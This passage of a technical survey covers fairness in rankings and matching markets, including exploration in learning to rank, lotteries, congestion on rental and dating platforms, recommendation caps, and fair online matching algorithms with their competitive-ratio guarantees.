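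Exploration can also be unfair to the items in a ranking. An algorithm that deliberately puts uncertain results on top may favour or neglect a whole group if the uncertainty differs between groups. Jia and Wang (2021), in *Calibrating Explore-Exploit Trade-off for Fair Online Learning to Rank*, add a safeguard to PairRank, an existing algorithm. PairRank sorts documents into blocks whose order is fairly certain, and shuffles the documents within each block to learn more about them.

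The new version first lists every possible pattern of two groups in the top places, such as A, A, B, A, B (a list of ten has 1,024). It keeps only the patterns that hold the accumulated gap in exposure below a fixed limit. It then fits PairRank's blocks to each pattern with as few known ordering mistakes as possible, and shows a ranking from the pattern with the fewest such mistakes. FairCo also adjusts for past exposure, but doesn't consider how uncertain its relevance estimates are.

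Jia and Wang report good results against earlier methods, using simulated clicks on two collections of search results. But the experimenters grouped the results by features such as the number of links to a page, and set the target ratio of exposure from the groups' true relevance. A real platform would also have to learn that ratio, which the tests did not examine.

### Drawing lots between people

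All these rules use chance to decide between participants, so they offer ex-ante fairness. This is easier to accept for a front-page slot that comes up thousands of times a day than for a single job. An applicant who loses a job to a coin toss may also feel that the employer avoided its duty to choose, and no one can tell from a single decision whether the employer really tossed a coin.

The main reply is that a fixed rule can be just as arbitrary. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* points out that choosing a candidate with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is close to random if the difference gives almost no information about merit. The employer can defend such a decision more easily, but that doesn't make it fairer. If many employers used the same rule, it would also shut out the same person every time.

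Devic and colleagues add an argument for lotteries that applies even without scarcity. Imagined applicants, each barely different from the next, could form a long line from a borrower who should clearly get a loan to one who clearly shouldn't. A fixed rule has to switch from yes to no somewhere along the line, so it treats two nearly identical people in opposite ways. A lottery can lower the chance of approval gradually.

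A lottery is also the only way to treat people equally when several matchings are equally good. If three equally suitable applicants compete for two jobs, one of them must be left out. *Fair-by-design matching* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm for choosing a lottery in which nobody's chance of being matched can rise without lowering the chance of someone who is no better off. In the example, each applicant gets a job with probability 2/3.

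These arguments are strongest when the platform can't tell people apart. They are weaker for chained intervals, which can force a board to give the bakery and the clinic equal chances even though it already has strong evidence that the bakery is better. The bakery can then complain that the board ignored evidence, rather than that it was unlucky. Where the stakes are high, an employer often has a better option than a lottery, such as a second interview.

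A lottery can also conflict with fairness between groups. Even if each page of ten results contains five men and five women on average, a single draw might contain eight men. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, note that the number of people from one group typically varies by about √k in a list of k places, or about three places out of ten. Their algorithm draws only rankings that meet the group limits, while still giving each person the required chance of appearing on each page. In their simulations, this reduced ranking quality by at most 6% compared with other methods.

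### When the estimates are biased or imprecise

Prejudiced ratings bias the posterior, so they distort a rule that follows it, just as they distort proportional exposure. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* acknowledges this and argues that the bias should be corrected in the posterior itself. For example, an admissions officer who thinks that private tutors inflate rich applicants' test scores should state what a given score implies about a rich applicant and about a poor one. Others can then examine and dispute that statement, which is harder when the officer just subtracts points from the scores.

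A posterior can also be unbiased but less precise for a minority, because the platform has seen fewer people like them. Suppose an employer knows that one candidate will perform at a level of 70, and expects a minority candidate to reach 75 with a standard deviation of 10. The minority candidate then has a 69% chance of being better, so full fairness under uncertainty gives them the job with 69% probability. If the standard deviation were 2, as it might be for a candidate from a familiar background, that probability would be over 99%. If the expected level were 65 instead, the larger standard deviation would raise the probability from under 1% to 31%. Under this rule, imprecision therefore improves the chances of weaker-looking members of a poorly understood group and reduces those of stronger-looking members.

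A platform can lose much more merit than in the film and conference experiments. In an example adapted from the same paper, a job portal recommends one person. A majority candidate has a known merit of 1. One of ten minority candidates has a merit of 1.1 and the others have 0, but which one has 1.1 is unknown. A portal that maximises expected merit recommends the majority candidate and gets 1. A fully fair portal must recommend each minority candidate with a 10% chance, because each has a 10% chance of being the best, and its expected merit is only 0.11.

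According to the paper, this has a benefit, because better information about the minority would be worth 0.99 to the fair portal and only 0.1 to the other. The fair portal therefore has a strong reason to invest in better interviews or tests. But attracting fewer minority applicants might be cheaper, so a regulator who imposed the rule would need to monitor who gets onto the list as well as how they are ranked.

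More ratings from the same prejudiced people will make estimates more precise but no less biased. Shen and colleagues show how an admissions office could represent suspected bias as uncertainty about the true order of applicants. The office must still judge how large the bias might be, and it can't learn this from the biased scores.

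## Rankings when each candidate can accept only a few matches

A news article can serve every reader who sees it, but a flat goes to one tenant and a job to one applicant. Once a listing is almost certain to be taken, most additional applicants will be unsuccessful.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are looking for a flat on a site with three listings, each with room for one tenant. Each person applies only to the listing at the top of their screen, and any landlord would accept any of them. If all three see the same ranking, they apply for the same flat, so one of them gets it and two flats stay empty. If the site rotates the ranking so that each person sees a different flat at the top, all three get one. The first case is an example of *congestion*, in which many users compete for a few options while similar ones go unnoticed.

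Now suppose the third landlord accepts only students, and only Cara is a student. Rotation still gives each flat the top place once, but it produces three matches only if Cara sees the third flat. If Cara is equally likely to see any of the three flats, the average is 2⅓ matches.

If none of the three is a student, the application to the third flat is always wasted. This doesn't reduce the number of matches when the other two flats have one room each, because they couldn't house a third person anyway. But if the first flat has two rooms, the site could house everyone by showing it to two people, whereas only two people find a room under equal exposure. Rules that share exposure equally or in proportion to merit are based on how often users see a listing, but the number of matches also depends on who sees it and how many others apply.

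### Optimising everyone's ranking together

Su, Bayoumi and Joachims (2021), in *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets*, jointly choose the employer rankings shown to all candidates. In their model, each candidate reads down their ranking and applies to the relevant employers. Each employer then reads down its applicants, sorted by how well they suit it, and replies to those it wants. A reply, such as an invitation to interview, counts as a match.

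Let eᵢⱼ be the exposure of employer j to candidate i, fᵢⱼ the probability that the candidate wants the job and gᵢⱼ the probability that the employer wants the candidate. If v(k) is the chance that an employer reads the k-th application in its pile, the expected number of matches is

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ E[v(rank of i among j's applicants)].

The function v represents limited capacity as limited attention. With v(k) = 1/k, an employer with ten suitable applicants replies to about 2.9 of them on average, so each additional application is worth less than the one before.

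The expectation is hard to compute because a candidate's place in the pile depends on which rivals apply, which in turn depends on the rivals' rankings. Su and colleagues replace the average of v over all possible ranks with v at the average rank, which is 1 plus the sum of fₖⱼeₖⱼ over the candidates k whom the employer prefers. This substitute never overstates the number of matches for the usual attention curves, which fall steeply at first and then flatten out. For example, if v is 1/rank and two preferred rivals each apply with probability 1/2, the true average is 0.58 and the substitute is 0.50.

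The algorithm uses the Frank–Wolfe technique to maximise this lower bound over one table of rank probabilities per candidate, then draws each candidate's ranking from their table. The bound isn't concave, so the search may find a good solution but not the best one.

Giving candidates different employers at the top of their rankings can produce many more matches than sorting by their preferences. In one constructed market, a hundred candidates all slightly prefer the same employer, and nobody on either side reads past second place. Sorting by the candidates' preferences yields at most about 11 matches, while putting a different employer first for each candidate yields at least 99. Each of those employers is only 1% less relevant to the candidate than the favourite.

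A stable matching doesn't solve the problem either. Su and colleagues give an example with three candidates and three employers where the stable matching gives candidates 1, 2 and 3 expected matches of 1, 1 and 0.01. Another assignment gives them 0.9, 1 and 0.9. This raises the total from 2.01 to 2.8 and greatly helps the third candidate, but the first candidate and their favourite employer would both prefer the stable matching.

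The tests were simulations based on real preferences, some of them filled in by statistical models:

| Expected matches | Conference networking (925 people) | Dating site (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by the user's own preference | 604 | 844 |
| Sort by the chance of mutual interest | 764 | 957 |
| Optimise all rankings jointly | 824 | 1,199 |

The joint method also left fewer people with very few matches. In synthetic markets, sorting by mutual interest did as well as the joint method when tastes were random, but no better than sorting by the user's own preference when everyone wanted the same partners. The joint method's advantage therefore depends on how similar people's tastes are.

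### Evidence from a room-rental site

*Managing Congestion in Two-Sided Platforms* (Calsamiglia, Doval and colleagues, 2023) studies a site for renting rooms by the month. The site sorted rooms by criteria such as how recently the landlord had posted them. Many rooms tied, and the site broke the ties with one random order that it used for every user, much like the site that showed Ana, Ben and Cara the same ranking.

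The data cover 1,202 people who searched for rooms in Barcelona between January 2018 and February 2020. They clicked on 89,624 of about two million search results and sent 8,542 requests to landlords. First place drew over 15% of clicks and tenth place about 4%. Once users had clicked on a room, however, they requested it about one time in ten whether it was first or twentieth, which suggests that position did not affect how much they liked it.

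Only 15% of the 45,462 rooms received a request, which Calsamiglia and colleagues take as a sign of severe congestion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data come from a 10% sample of users, whose 8,542 requests could have reached only 19% of the rooms even if each had gone to a different room. The clicks are better evidence, since the most popular fifth of rooms received almost 70% of them.

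To predict the effects of other rankings, the researchers estimated two models. The first estimates users' tastes from which of their clicked rooms they requested, taking into account price, location, amenities and whether the user fitted the landlord's stated preferences. The second predicts clicks from a room's position and its expected appeal. The researchers then reordered the results within each search and recalculated the clicks and requests.

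Random order reduced congestion only slightly. One likely reason is that each search showed about twelve rooms, and shuffling them doesn't bring in rooms that rarely appear in any search. Ranking by each renter's estimated tastes increased congestion substantially, because those estimates largely agreed on which rooms are best.

Mixing the two orders, with less than a tenth of the weight on personal taste and the rest on chance, worked better than the site's own ranking. Users requested rooms they liked as much as before, with less congestion. When the researchers scrambled the identities of the rooms between searches, so that users no longer wanted the same ones, personalisation led users to request rooms they liked more without adding congestion.

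The true trade-off may be milder than the main estimate. The model can't explain most of renters' tastes, and the simulations leave out the unexplained part, so they make renters look more alike than they are. In simulations where three groups of users had different tastes, a little personalisation raised utility faster and added less congestion.

### Capping how often each person is recommended

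A more direct remedy is to limit how often the platform recommends each person. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) tried this on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service, in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*. CoupLink's recommendations mostly go to men. A man can "like" a woman, and she can like him back. The paper calls a mutual like a "date", although a mutual like only lets the pair exchange messages. The platform predicts each pair's chance of a date by multiplying the chances that the man logs in, that he likes the woman, that she logs in and that she likes him back.

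Recommending to each man the women he is most likely to date puts the same few women on many men's lists. The Gale–Shapley algorithm, also known as *deferred acceptance*, can instead build the lists before anyone sees them. It makes offers on each man's behalf until his list is full, and provisionally keeps the best offers each woman receives, up to a cap.

This would be slow on a large platform, but a shortcut works if both sides rank each other by the chance of a date. The computer can go through all pairs from most to least likely to date, and add each pair if the man's list has room and the woman is below her cap. The result is the same because a later offer is never better than one a woman already holds, so she never replaces one.

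The choice of cap can greatly affect the expected number of dates. Suppose Ken has a 9% chance of a date with Aya and 3% with Yui, and Ryo has 8% with Aya and 1% with Yui. Each man sees one woman. If each woman may appear on only one list, the procedure pairs Ken with Aya and Ryo with Yui, for 0.10 expected dates. Recommending Aya to both men gives 0.17, which is still far less than one date for her. Sekiya and colleagues therefore propose capping each woman's expected number of dates instead of the number of lists she appears on. If a recommendation would take a woman over her cap, the platform makes it with the probability that brings her expected dates exactly to the cap.

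They also count *effective dates*, assuming that a woman with several dates on one day picks one at random to pursue. If her expected number of dates is μ, her expected number of effective dates is about 1 − e^(−μ). Raising μ from 1.5 to 3 adds 1.5 dates but only 0.17 effective ones.

In a simulation with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, a cap of 1.5 expected dates a day gave the most effective dates:

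| | Current rule | Cap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates per man | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| Effective dates per man | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Chance that a woman gets any date | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Chance that a man gets any date | 4.9% | 4.0% |

The cap limits only a few very popular women, and tighter caps did worse. The cap helps previously overlooked women, but fewer men get a date. Whether this is fairer depends on which side the platform considers and how much it trusts the assumption behind effective dates.

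In January 2026, CoupLink used the cap for two weeks in the Kanto region around Tokyo, with the Kansai and Tokai regions as the comparison. Women in Kanto received about 0.26 more likes on average. The numbers of dates and effective dates and the share of people with a date did not detectably change, and messages fell slightly.

Effective dates did rise after the researchers excluded the 0.1% of daily records with the most sought-after women. These women had received 4.6% of all recommendations but exchanged messages after a date only about a third as often as others did. That suggests attention was wasted, but excluding these women also removes the people from whom the cap takes attention. Sekiya and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two areas can't give reliable margins of error. The experiment supports the claim that the cap spreads likes more evenly, but it doesn't establish whether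 the cap produces more dates.

### Spreading recommendations across the people who receive them

In New York, pupils rank high school programmes and a central algorithm assigns the places. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted to tell pupils about strong programmes near home where they had at least a 99% predicted chance of a place. But those predictions assume that nobody else changes their application. In a simulation where every eligible pupil heard about every suitable programme and a fifth of the pupils followed a recommendation, the programmes accepted only 70% of those who applied on this advice.

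The researchers then capped the number of recommendations for each programme, lowering the caps until simulated acceptance rates stayed above 80%. With caps alone, acceptance rose to 98%, but matches to recommended programmes fell from 1,597 to 1,520. Matches rose to 1,744 when the platform also spread the same number of recommendations over more pupils, by giving more weight to each pupil's first recommendation than to the second. A pupil can take only one place, so a second recommendation adds less than a first recommendation to someone else.

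This rule also helped the pupils with the fewest options. The share of applicants who got in rose from 51.6% to 76.2% among those eligible for only one programme, and from 91.3% to 95.8% among those eligible for five or more.

A randomised trial followed in the 2025–26 admissions round. Of the 444 pupils whose families received the emails, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme and 5.6% got a place in one, compared with 10.5% and 3.3% of the control group. The difference in places could be due to chance (p = 0.071). No recommended programme rejected any of these pupils. However, the trial compared capped recommendations with no recommendations, and 444 pupils were unlikely to overwhelm 15 programmes. The evidence that caps prevent congestion in New York therefore still comes from the simulations.

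Trials on VolunteerMatch, a site that connects volunteers with organisations, tested a similar idea. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* describes SmartSort, which ranks opportunities by a simple score and grew out of theoretical work on lowering an opportunity's score after each sign-up. In the Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California trials, the number of opportunities with at least one sign-up a week rose by about 8%, with no significant fall in total sign-ups. According to Stanford University (2026), the site has since made SmartSort its default.

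### Keeping users as the goal

In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) argue that most platforms ultimately care about retention, the share of users who stay, and so should not aim for either the most matches or fair exposure. Maximising matches gives popular users more than they need, while others get none and leave. Fair exposure helps only if each user's fair share happens to be what would persuade them to stay.

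The MRet algorithm first estimates how each user's chance of staying depends on their number of matches so far. When someone visits, it scores each candidate by how much the recommendation would raise the visitor's chance of staying plus how much it would raise the candidate's.

Suppose each match raises a visitor's chance of staying by 10 percentage points. He has a 30% chance of matching with Mia, who already has ten matches and will stay anyway. He has a 20% chance of matching with Zoe, whose first match would raise her chance of staying from 60% to 75%. Recommending Mia adds about 3 points in total. Recommending Zoe adds 2 points for him and 3 for her, so Zoe ranks higher.

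Finding the best list is computationally intractable because the value of each match to the visitor depends on the other matches. If each further match adds less than the last, MRet can score candidates separately and sort them by score, which maximises a lower bound on the total gain. In a market small enough to check every list, the sorted lists did almost as well as the best ones.

In simulations with 2,000 synthetic users, maximising matches kept about as many users as random recommendations did, despite making far more matches. MRet kept the most users, with about 70% as many matches as the match-maximising method. FairCo, the controller that gives exposure in proportion to merit, kept fewer users than MRet even at its best setting, and so did a version with equal exposure. FairCo's matches often went to users who already had enough to stay, while others had too few.

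The methods ranked differently in simulations based on a Japanese dating platform, where most pairs had almost no chance of matching. MRet was still best, but maximising matches now retained more users than FairCo or random recommendations did. When suitable partners are this rare, spreading exposure mostly produces recommendations that don't lead to matches.

These tests favour MRet because the simulated users stay or leave according to the kind of curve MRet is designed to exploit. The curves for the dating platform came from records of who logged in again the following month. Users with more matches returned more often, but keen users probably get more matches and would return more often anyway, so an extra match may raise someone's chance of returning by less than the curve implies. Kishimoto and colleagues have not tested MRet on live users.

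Retention is also a poor guide to who needs help. Under MRet, someone with no matches gets priority only if a match would make them more likely to stay. A worker in a town with a single job platform may stay even if it serves them badly, so MRet would give them little priority.

### When the total and the worst-off part ways

Suppose three people can each apply for one of two flats, and each flat takes one tenant. The first landlord finds each applicant suitable with probability 1/2, and the second with probability 1/5.

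| Applications to each flat | First flat let | Second flat let | Expected lettings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Moving one application to the second flat raises the total and helps the worse-off landlord. The third applicant for the first flat adds only 0.125 to its chance of being let, because one of the other two will probably be suitable, but would add 0.20 at the second. Moving another application still helps the second landlord but lowers the total. Spreading attention therefore serves both aims as long as one more application is more likely to produce a match at the neglected listing than at the crowded one. This condition is most likely to hold when users agree on what they want and the neglected options are nearly as good, and least likely when few pairs suit each other.

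The first move, however, makes the applicants' chances unequal. When all three apply for the first flat, each has a 29% chance of getting it. After the move, the two who still apply there have 37.5% each, but the one sent to the second flat has only 20%. If the site decides by lot whom to send there, everyone's chance beforehand is about 32%, up from 29%. If it always sends the same person, the others gain but that person loses and would do better to ignore the ranking. Su and colleagues found a similar problem in their dating data, where only a small proportion of users would gain by switching to the jointly optimised ranking while everyone else kept the old one.

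## Online matching that raises the lowest service rate

Users make the final choice from a ranking, but a platform that assigns drivers, beds or appointments itself also decides who gets nothing. One natural measure of its fairness is the *service rate*, the share of a group's arrivals that the platform serves. Ma and Xu (2024), in *Promoting Fairness Among Dynamic Agents in Online-Matching Markets*, study how far an algorithm can raise the lowest service rate of any group, continuing work that Ma and colleagues began in 2020.

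In their model, the offline side consists of servers, such as drivers, and server i has capacity bᵢ. Each arriving customer belongs to a type, which determines the servers that can help them. Type j arrives at a known, steady average rate of λⱼ a day, and the platform either assigns each customer to a suitable server with capacity left or refuses them. If Xⱼ is the number of type-j customers it serves in a day, the platform maximises

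minⱼ E[Xⱼ] / λⱼ.

This is ex-ante fairness, and an auditor could estimate it by pooling the records of many days.

With one server, first-come-first-served is as fair as any planner could be, because every type is equally likely to arrive early when arrival rates are steady. It would be unfair to a type that tends to arrive late, as night workers might, but no such type exists in the model. With several servers, the platform also needs a way to choose between them.

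### A benchmark and a sampling rule

Suppose a taxi firm has six cars and two wheelchair-accessible vans, each available for one trip this evening. It expects nine riders who can use either kind of vehicle and one who needs a van.

The benchmark linear program replaces the random arrivals with their averages. Let xᵢⱼ be the average number of type-j customers whom server i serves. The program finds the largest s for which

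- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every server i
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≥ s λⱼ for every type j.

The averages of any planner, even one who knew every arrival in advance, satisfy these conditions with s equal to the planner's lowest service rate. So no planner's lowest service rate can exceed the program's optimal value, s\*, or 100% if s\* is larger than 1. The value s\* is the share of every type's expected demand that supply could cover. It is 0.8 for the taxi firm, which has eight vehicles for ten riders. In the solution, the vans carry an average of 0.8 wheelchair users and 1.2 other riders.

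Ma and Xu's algorithm, SAMP, turns the solution into probabilities. When a customer of type j arrives, SAMP picks server i with probability xᵢⱼ/(s\*λⱼ). If that server has capacity left, it serves the customer. Otherwise SAMP refuses the customer, even if another suitable server is free. At the taxi firm, SAMP always picks a van for a wheelchair user. For other riders, it picks a car with probability 5/6 and a van with probability 1/6.

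The vans then get an average of 1 + 9/6 = 2.5 requests for two trips. In general, a server with capacity b gets at most b/s\* requests on average and serves the first b. If it gets the full b/s\*, it serves E[min(N, b)] customers on average, where N is a Poisson random number with mean b/s\*. A customer's type has no effect on whether they are among the first b, so all types that request the same server have the same chance of being served. Here that chance is 65% for the vans and 74% for the cars, so the service rates are 65% for wheelchair users and 72% for everyone else.

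Dividing the lowest rate by the planner's limit gives the guarantee. If b is the smallest capacity of any server, SAMP's competitive ratio is at least

max(s\*, 1) × E[min(N, b)] / b.

| Smallest capacity | s\* = 0.5 | s\* = 1 | s\* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.87 | over 0.99 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

Fairness is hardest to achieve when supply just equals demand. Some servers get two requests while others get none, and a planner who knew the requests in advance could have spread them more evenly. When supply is very short, nearly every server is busy whatever the platform does, and when supply is ample, few customers are sent to a busy server. The ratio can be high even when service is poor. With capacities of 1, SAMP guarantees a service rate of only 43% at s\* = 0.5, compared with 63% at s\* = 1 and 79% at s\* = 2.

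Despite its guarantee, SAMP isn't the best rule in every market. If the taxi firm sent cars before vans and never refused anyone it could carry, it would serve about 72% of wheelchair users and 76% of other riders, more of both groups than under SAMP.

### The cost of never refusing

Never refusing anyone can work very badly in other cases. Ma and Xu's example works like a helpline with 100 volunteers, each of whom can take one call per shift. Every volunteer speaks English and one rare language that no other volunteer speaks. On average, each shift brings 99 English-speaking callers and 1/100 of a caller for each rare language, or one rare-language caller in total.

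A planner who knew in advance who would call could keep the right volunteer free and serve nearly everyone. A helpline that never refuses a caller it can serve uses up its volunteers at a steady pace, so the average volunteer is free for only half the shift. Whatever order it uses them in, there is at least one rare language whose callers get through only about half the time. The competitive ratio of any such rule is therefore at most 1/2.

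The helpline can do better by turning away English speakers for the first part of the shift. If it does this for a share τ of the shift, it serves a share 1 − τ of English speakers, and the average volunteer is free for a share τ + 1/2 − τ²/2 of the shift. Both shares equal √3 − 1, or about 0.732, when τ = 2 − √3, or about 27% of the shift. Refusing later would be less useful, since early refusals give the helpline more time to see which rare-language callers turn up. Ma and Xu prove that no rule can do better in this market as the helpline grows, so no algorithm can guarantee more than 0.732.

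| Rule | English speakers served | Rare-language callers served |
|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | nearly all | 50% |
| SAMP | 63% | 63% |
| Refuse a third of English speakers at random | 67% | 67% |
| Refuse all English speakers for the first 27% of the shift | 73% | 73% |
| Planner with foresight | nearly all | nearly all |

### Is the gap still open?

These results put the best possible guarantee between 0.632, which SAMP achieves, and 0.732. Later work has narrowed the gap for a different problem, *edge-weighted* matching, in which each possible match has a value and the platform maximises the total. *Edge-weighted Online Stochastic Matching* (2022) was the first to beat 0.632 for this problem, and *Edge-weighted Online Stochastic Matching Under Jaillet-Lu LP* (Yan, 2025) reached 0.662 for any set of values.

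Yan's result implies the same guarantee for the lowest service rate. Suppose an opponent chooses a weight for each type's service rate, and the platform then maximises the weighted total. Yan's algorithm achieves 0.662 of the planner's total whatever the weights. By the minimax theorem, some random mixture of rules therefore achieves 0.662 of the planner's lowest service rate without knowing the weights. This step is an inference from a result about totals, but it uses the same arrival model as Ma and Xu.

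*Online Matching under KIID* (2025) still gives 0.732 as the upper limit for fairness among arriving customers. For the weighted problem, *The Power of Multiple Choices in Online Stochastic Matching* (Huang, Shu and Yan, 2022) proved that no algorithm can reach 0.703. That bound would also apply to fairness if the planner in the paper's example served every type at the same rate, but nobody has shown that it does. The open range for fairness is therefore 0.662 to 0.732.

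Fairness is easier to guarantee among drivers or other servers (the offline side) than among arriving customers. *Optimal Online Stochastic Matching* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) proves a guarantee of 0.8206 for the offline side, which is higher than any rule can guarantee for customers, but it gives no fast algorithm that achieves this.

### Groups that overlap

So far each type has been its own group. Regulators usually care about broader groups, such as people of one ethnicity or from one district, and one person can belong to several.

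Suppose a shelter has one free bed a night, and the city checks its service rate for nine protected groups. On average, one person a night belongs to all nine groups, and one more person a night belongs to each group alone. First-come-first-served gives each of these ten types a 10% service rate, so every group's rate is 10%. If the shelter holds the bed all night for someone in all nine groups, such a person arrives and gets it on 63% of nights. Since each group averages two arrivals a night, every group's rate rises to about 32%. As the number of groups grows, the rate under first-come-first-served falls towards zero, while the rate from holding the bed stays at about 32%.

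Ma and Xu use this example to show that first-come-first-served has no guarantee when groups overlap, even with a single server. But the 32% comes entirely from people who belong to every group, and people who belong to only one get no bed.

For groups, the linear program also needs a condition that the platform can't serve more people of a type than arrive. Without it, a solution could count a whole group as served by serving its easiest members repeatedly. The group version of SAMP may also refuse some customers before drawing a server if their groups are already well served. The middle column of the table above gives its guarantee, which applies whether supply is short or ample.

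SAMP also leaves drivers idle, because it sends each customer to a single random driver even if that driver is taken and others are free. If 100 customers of one type are expected and 100 drivers can serve any of them, some drivers get several requests and others get none, so only 63% of customers get a ride. Using any free driver would serve 96%. Ma and Xu's second algorithm, RESERVE, avoids this by setting aside a pool of servers for each type before the day begins. If the linear program allocates 2.4 servers to a type, RESERVE sets aside two with probability 0.6 and three with probability 0.4. Customers of that type then use their pool in order of arrival.

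RESERVE's guarantee depends on the smallest arrival rate in the same way that SAMP's depends on the smallest capacity. RESERVE's guarantee is 0.87 if every type has at least 10 expected arrivals, and 0.96 if every type has at least 100. SAMP therefore suits markets where every server has a large capacity, and RESERVE suits markets without rare types. Neither has a good guarantee on the helpline, which has both low-capacity servers and rare types.

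### Fairness on a single day

Ma and Xu also define *short-run fairness*, which is the lowest service rate each day among the types that arrived that day, averaged over days. Each day's service rates are averages over the algorithm's random choices, so a fair lottery between two customers counts as a service rate of one half for each.

The two measures can favour different decisions. Suppose a doctor has one appointment a day. On average, one ordinary patient comes each day, and one patient with a rare condition comes every thousand days. If the doctor chose between them in proportion to how common they are, the ordinary patient would nearly always get the appointment when both came on the same day. Rare patients would be seen only when nobody else came, which happens 37% of the time, while the service rate for ordinary patients would be 63%. If the doctor instead favours the rare patient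 in at least 42% of these clashes, both rates reach 63%, because clashes are too infrequent to lower the rate for ordinary patients noticeably.

Short-run fairness is difficult even with one server, because the platform must decide on the first customer without knowing whether a second will come. Suppose the doctor gets an average of one patient a day, and each patient is of a different type. First-come-first-served scores 1 on days with at most one patient and 0 on busier days, for an average of 0.736. A planner who knew the day's arrivals in advance would hold a lottery among them, scoring 1/2 with two patients and 1/3 with three. The planner's average is 0.853, which gives first-come-first-served a ratio of 0.863. Ma and Xu prove that no online rule can exceed a ratio of 0.942 in this case.

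When many customers are expected, an online rule can come close to the planner's lottery. If a server expects 100 customers and can take 40, the algorithm randomly chooses 40 of the first 121 places in the queue before anyone arrives, so each of the first 121 customers has the same chance of being served. The extra 21 places allow for days when more than 100 customers come, and the loss from this margin shrinks as expected arrivals grow. These results cover only one kind of server, and Ma and Xu found no suitable benchmark program for several kinds.

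### A test on Chicago ride-hailing data

Ma and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulations based on ride-hailing trips in Chicago between 6 and 7 p.m. in September 2020. They divided riders into 484 types by where each trip started and ended, and set arrival rates and driver capacities from the average number of trips. Each simulation had 1,000 trials.

When each type was its own group, the lowest service rate was higher under SAMP than under either the greedy rule or Ranking, which uses one random priority order. All three did worst relative to the benchmark when supply equalled demand, as the theory predicts.

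SAMP's advantage is puzzling, however. As the paper describes the network, only drivers from a rider's starting area can serve that rider, and all drivers in an area share one pool of capacity. SAMP therefore has only one pool to draw for each rider, so it should serve exactly the same riders as the greedy rule.

A second test grouped riders by destination. Here SAMP does differ from the greedy rule, because it refuses some riders outright. The greedy rule was best when the smallest capacity and arrival rate were two or three, but SAMP and RESERVE overtook it once both exceeded about five. A platform with many small types might therefore be less fair if it adopted SAMP or RESERVE.

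### When arrivals follow no known pattern

All these guarantees rely on known arrival rates. A food bank may not know what donations will come tomorrow or who will be able to use them. *Class Fairness in Online Matching* (Hosseini, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies this adversarial case, where the recipients are present from the start and the items arrive one by one. Each recipient can take one item and belongs to a *class*, such as a district, and the food bank should treat the classes equally.

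They adapt two standards of fairness:

- *Class envy-freeness* compares what a class received with the most it could have used from another class's items. At a level of 1/2, it received at least half that much.
- *Class proportionality* compares it with a fair share. The class imagines dividing all the items into as many bundles as there are classes, as evenly as possible for its own needs, and then getting the worst bundle.

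If there is only one item and it can't be divided, the class that doesn't get it will envy the class that does, so the researchers ignore one item when they measure envy. They also require the food bank not to waste items that someone could use, because otherwise it could prevent envy by throwing everything away.

Suppose the north and the south of a city have three shelters each. The first donation suits the first shelter in either district, the second suits the second shelter and the third suits the third. To keep things even, the food bank gives the first donation to the north and the second to the south. It must give the third to one of the districts, and it chooses the south. The fourth donation suits only the first shelter in each district. The northern one already has its item, so the donation goes to the south. The south now has three items and the north has one, although the north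 could have used all three of the south's items instead of its own. Even if we ignore one of those three, the north has half as many items as it could have used.

An opponent can do this to any deterministic rule, so none can guarantee more than 1/2. The Match-and-Shift algorithm achieves 1/2 by keeping the classes in a queue. Each item goes to the first class in the queue with an unmatched recipient who can use it, and that class then moves to the back. If the north ends up with t items, the south can have received at most t + 1 items that suit the north's unserved shelters, because the south moves behind the north after each one. The north's t served shelters could have used at most t more of the south's items. If one item is ignored, the north could therefore have used at most 2t of the south's items, and its own t items are at least half of that number.

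When the food bank can divide items, it can split each one equally among the classes that can use it, then give each class's share to the recipients in that class who have the least so far. This guarantees 0.632 on both standards, the best possible for proportionality. Randomly rounding a version of this division to whole items gives 0.593 for proportionality.

These fair rules guaranteed only half of the largest possible number of matches, whereas rules that ignore class can guarantee 0.632 of that number. Hosseini and colleagues asked whether a rule could guarantee more than half and still limit envy. *Beyond the Half-Approximation* (Borst and Springer, 2026) presents such a rule for divisible items. The rule treats classes equally until the recipients who can use an item have received a fraction γ of their capacity, then gives the item to whoever has least, regardless of class. It guarantees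 envy-freeness to a factor of 1 − e^(−γ) and a share of the largest total equal to 1 − e^(γ−1)/(γ + 1).

| γ | Envy-freeness | Share of the largest total | Most that any rule this fair can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The last column is the paper's new upper bound for rules that waste nothing. It leaves little room for improvement at low γ, so a platform that wants only moderate protection against envy already has a nearly optimal rule. For indivisible items, a randomised version keeps the same totals but guarantees envy-freeness of only γ/2, and only on average over its random choices.

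### Water-filling

Giving each new item to whoever has least is called *water-filling*. In *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal*, Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg (2026) prove that it is the best policy against worst-case arrivals for nearly every objective that favours equality. The resources must be divisible, and the objective must treat all recipients alike and never improve when resources move from someone with less to someone with more. The smallest share, the product of the shares and the total matched all meet these conditions.

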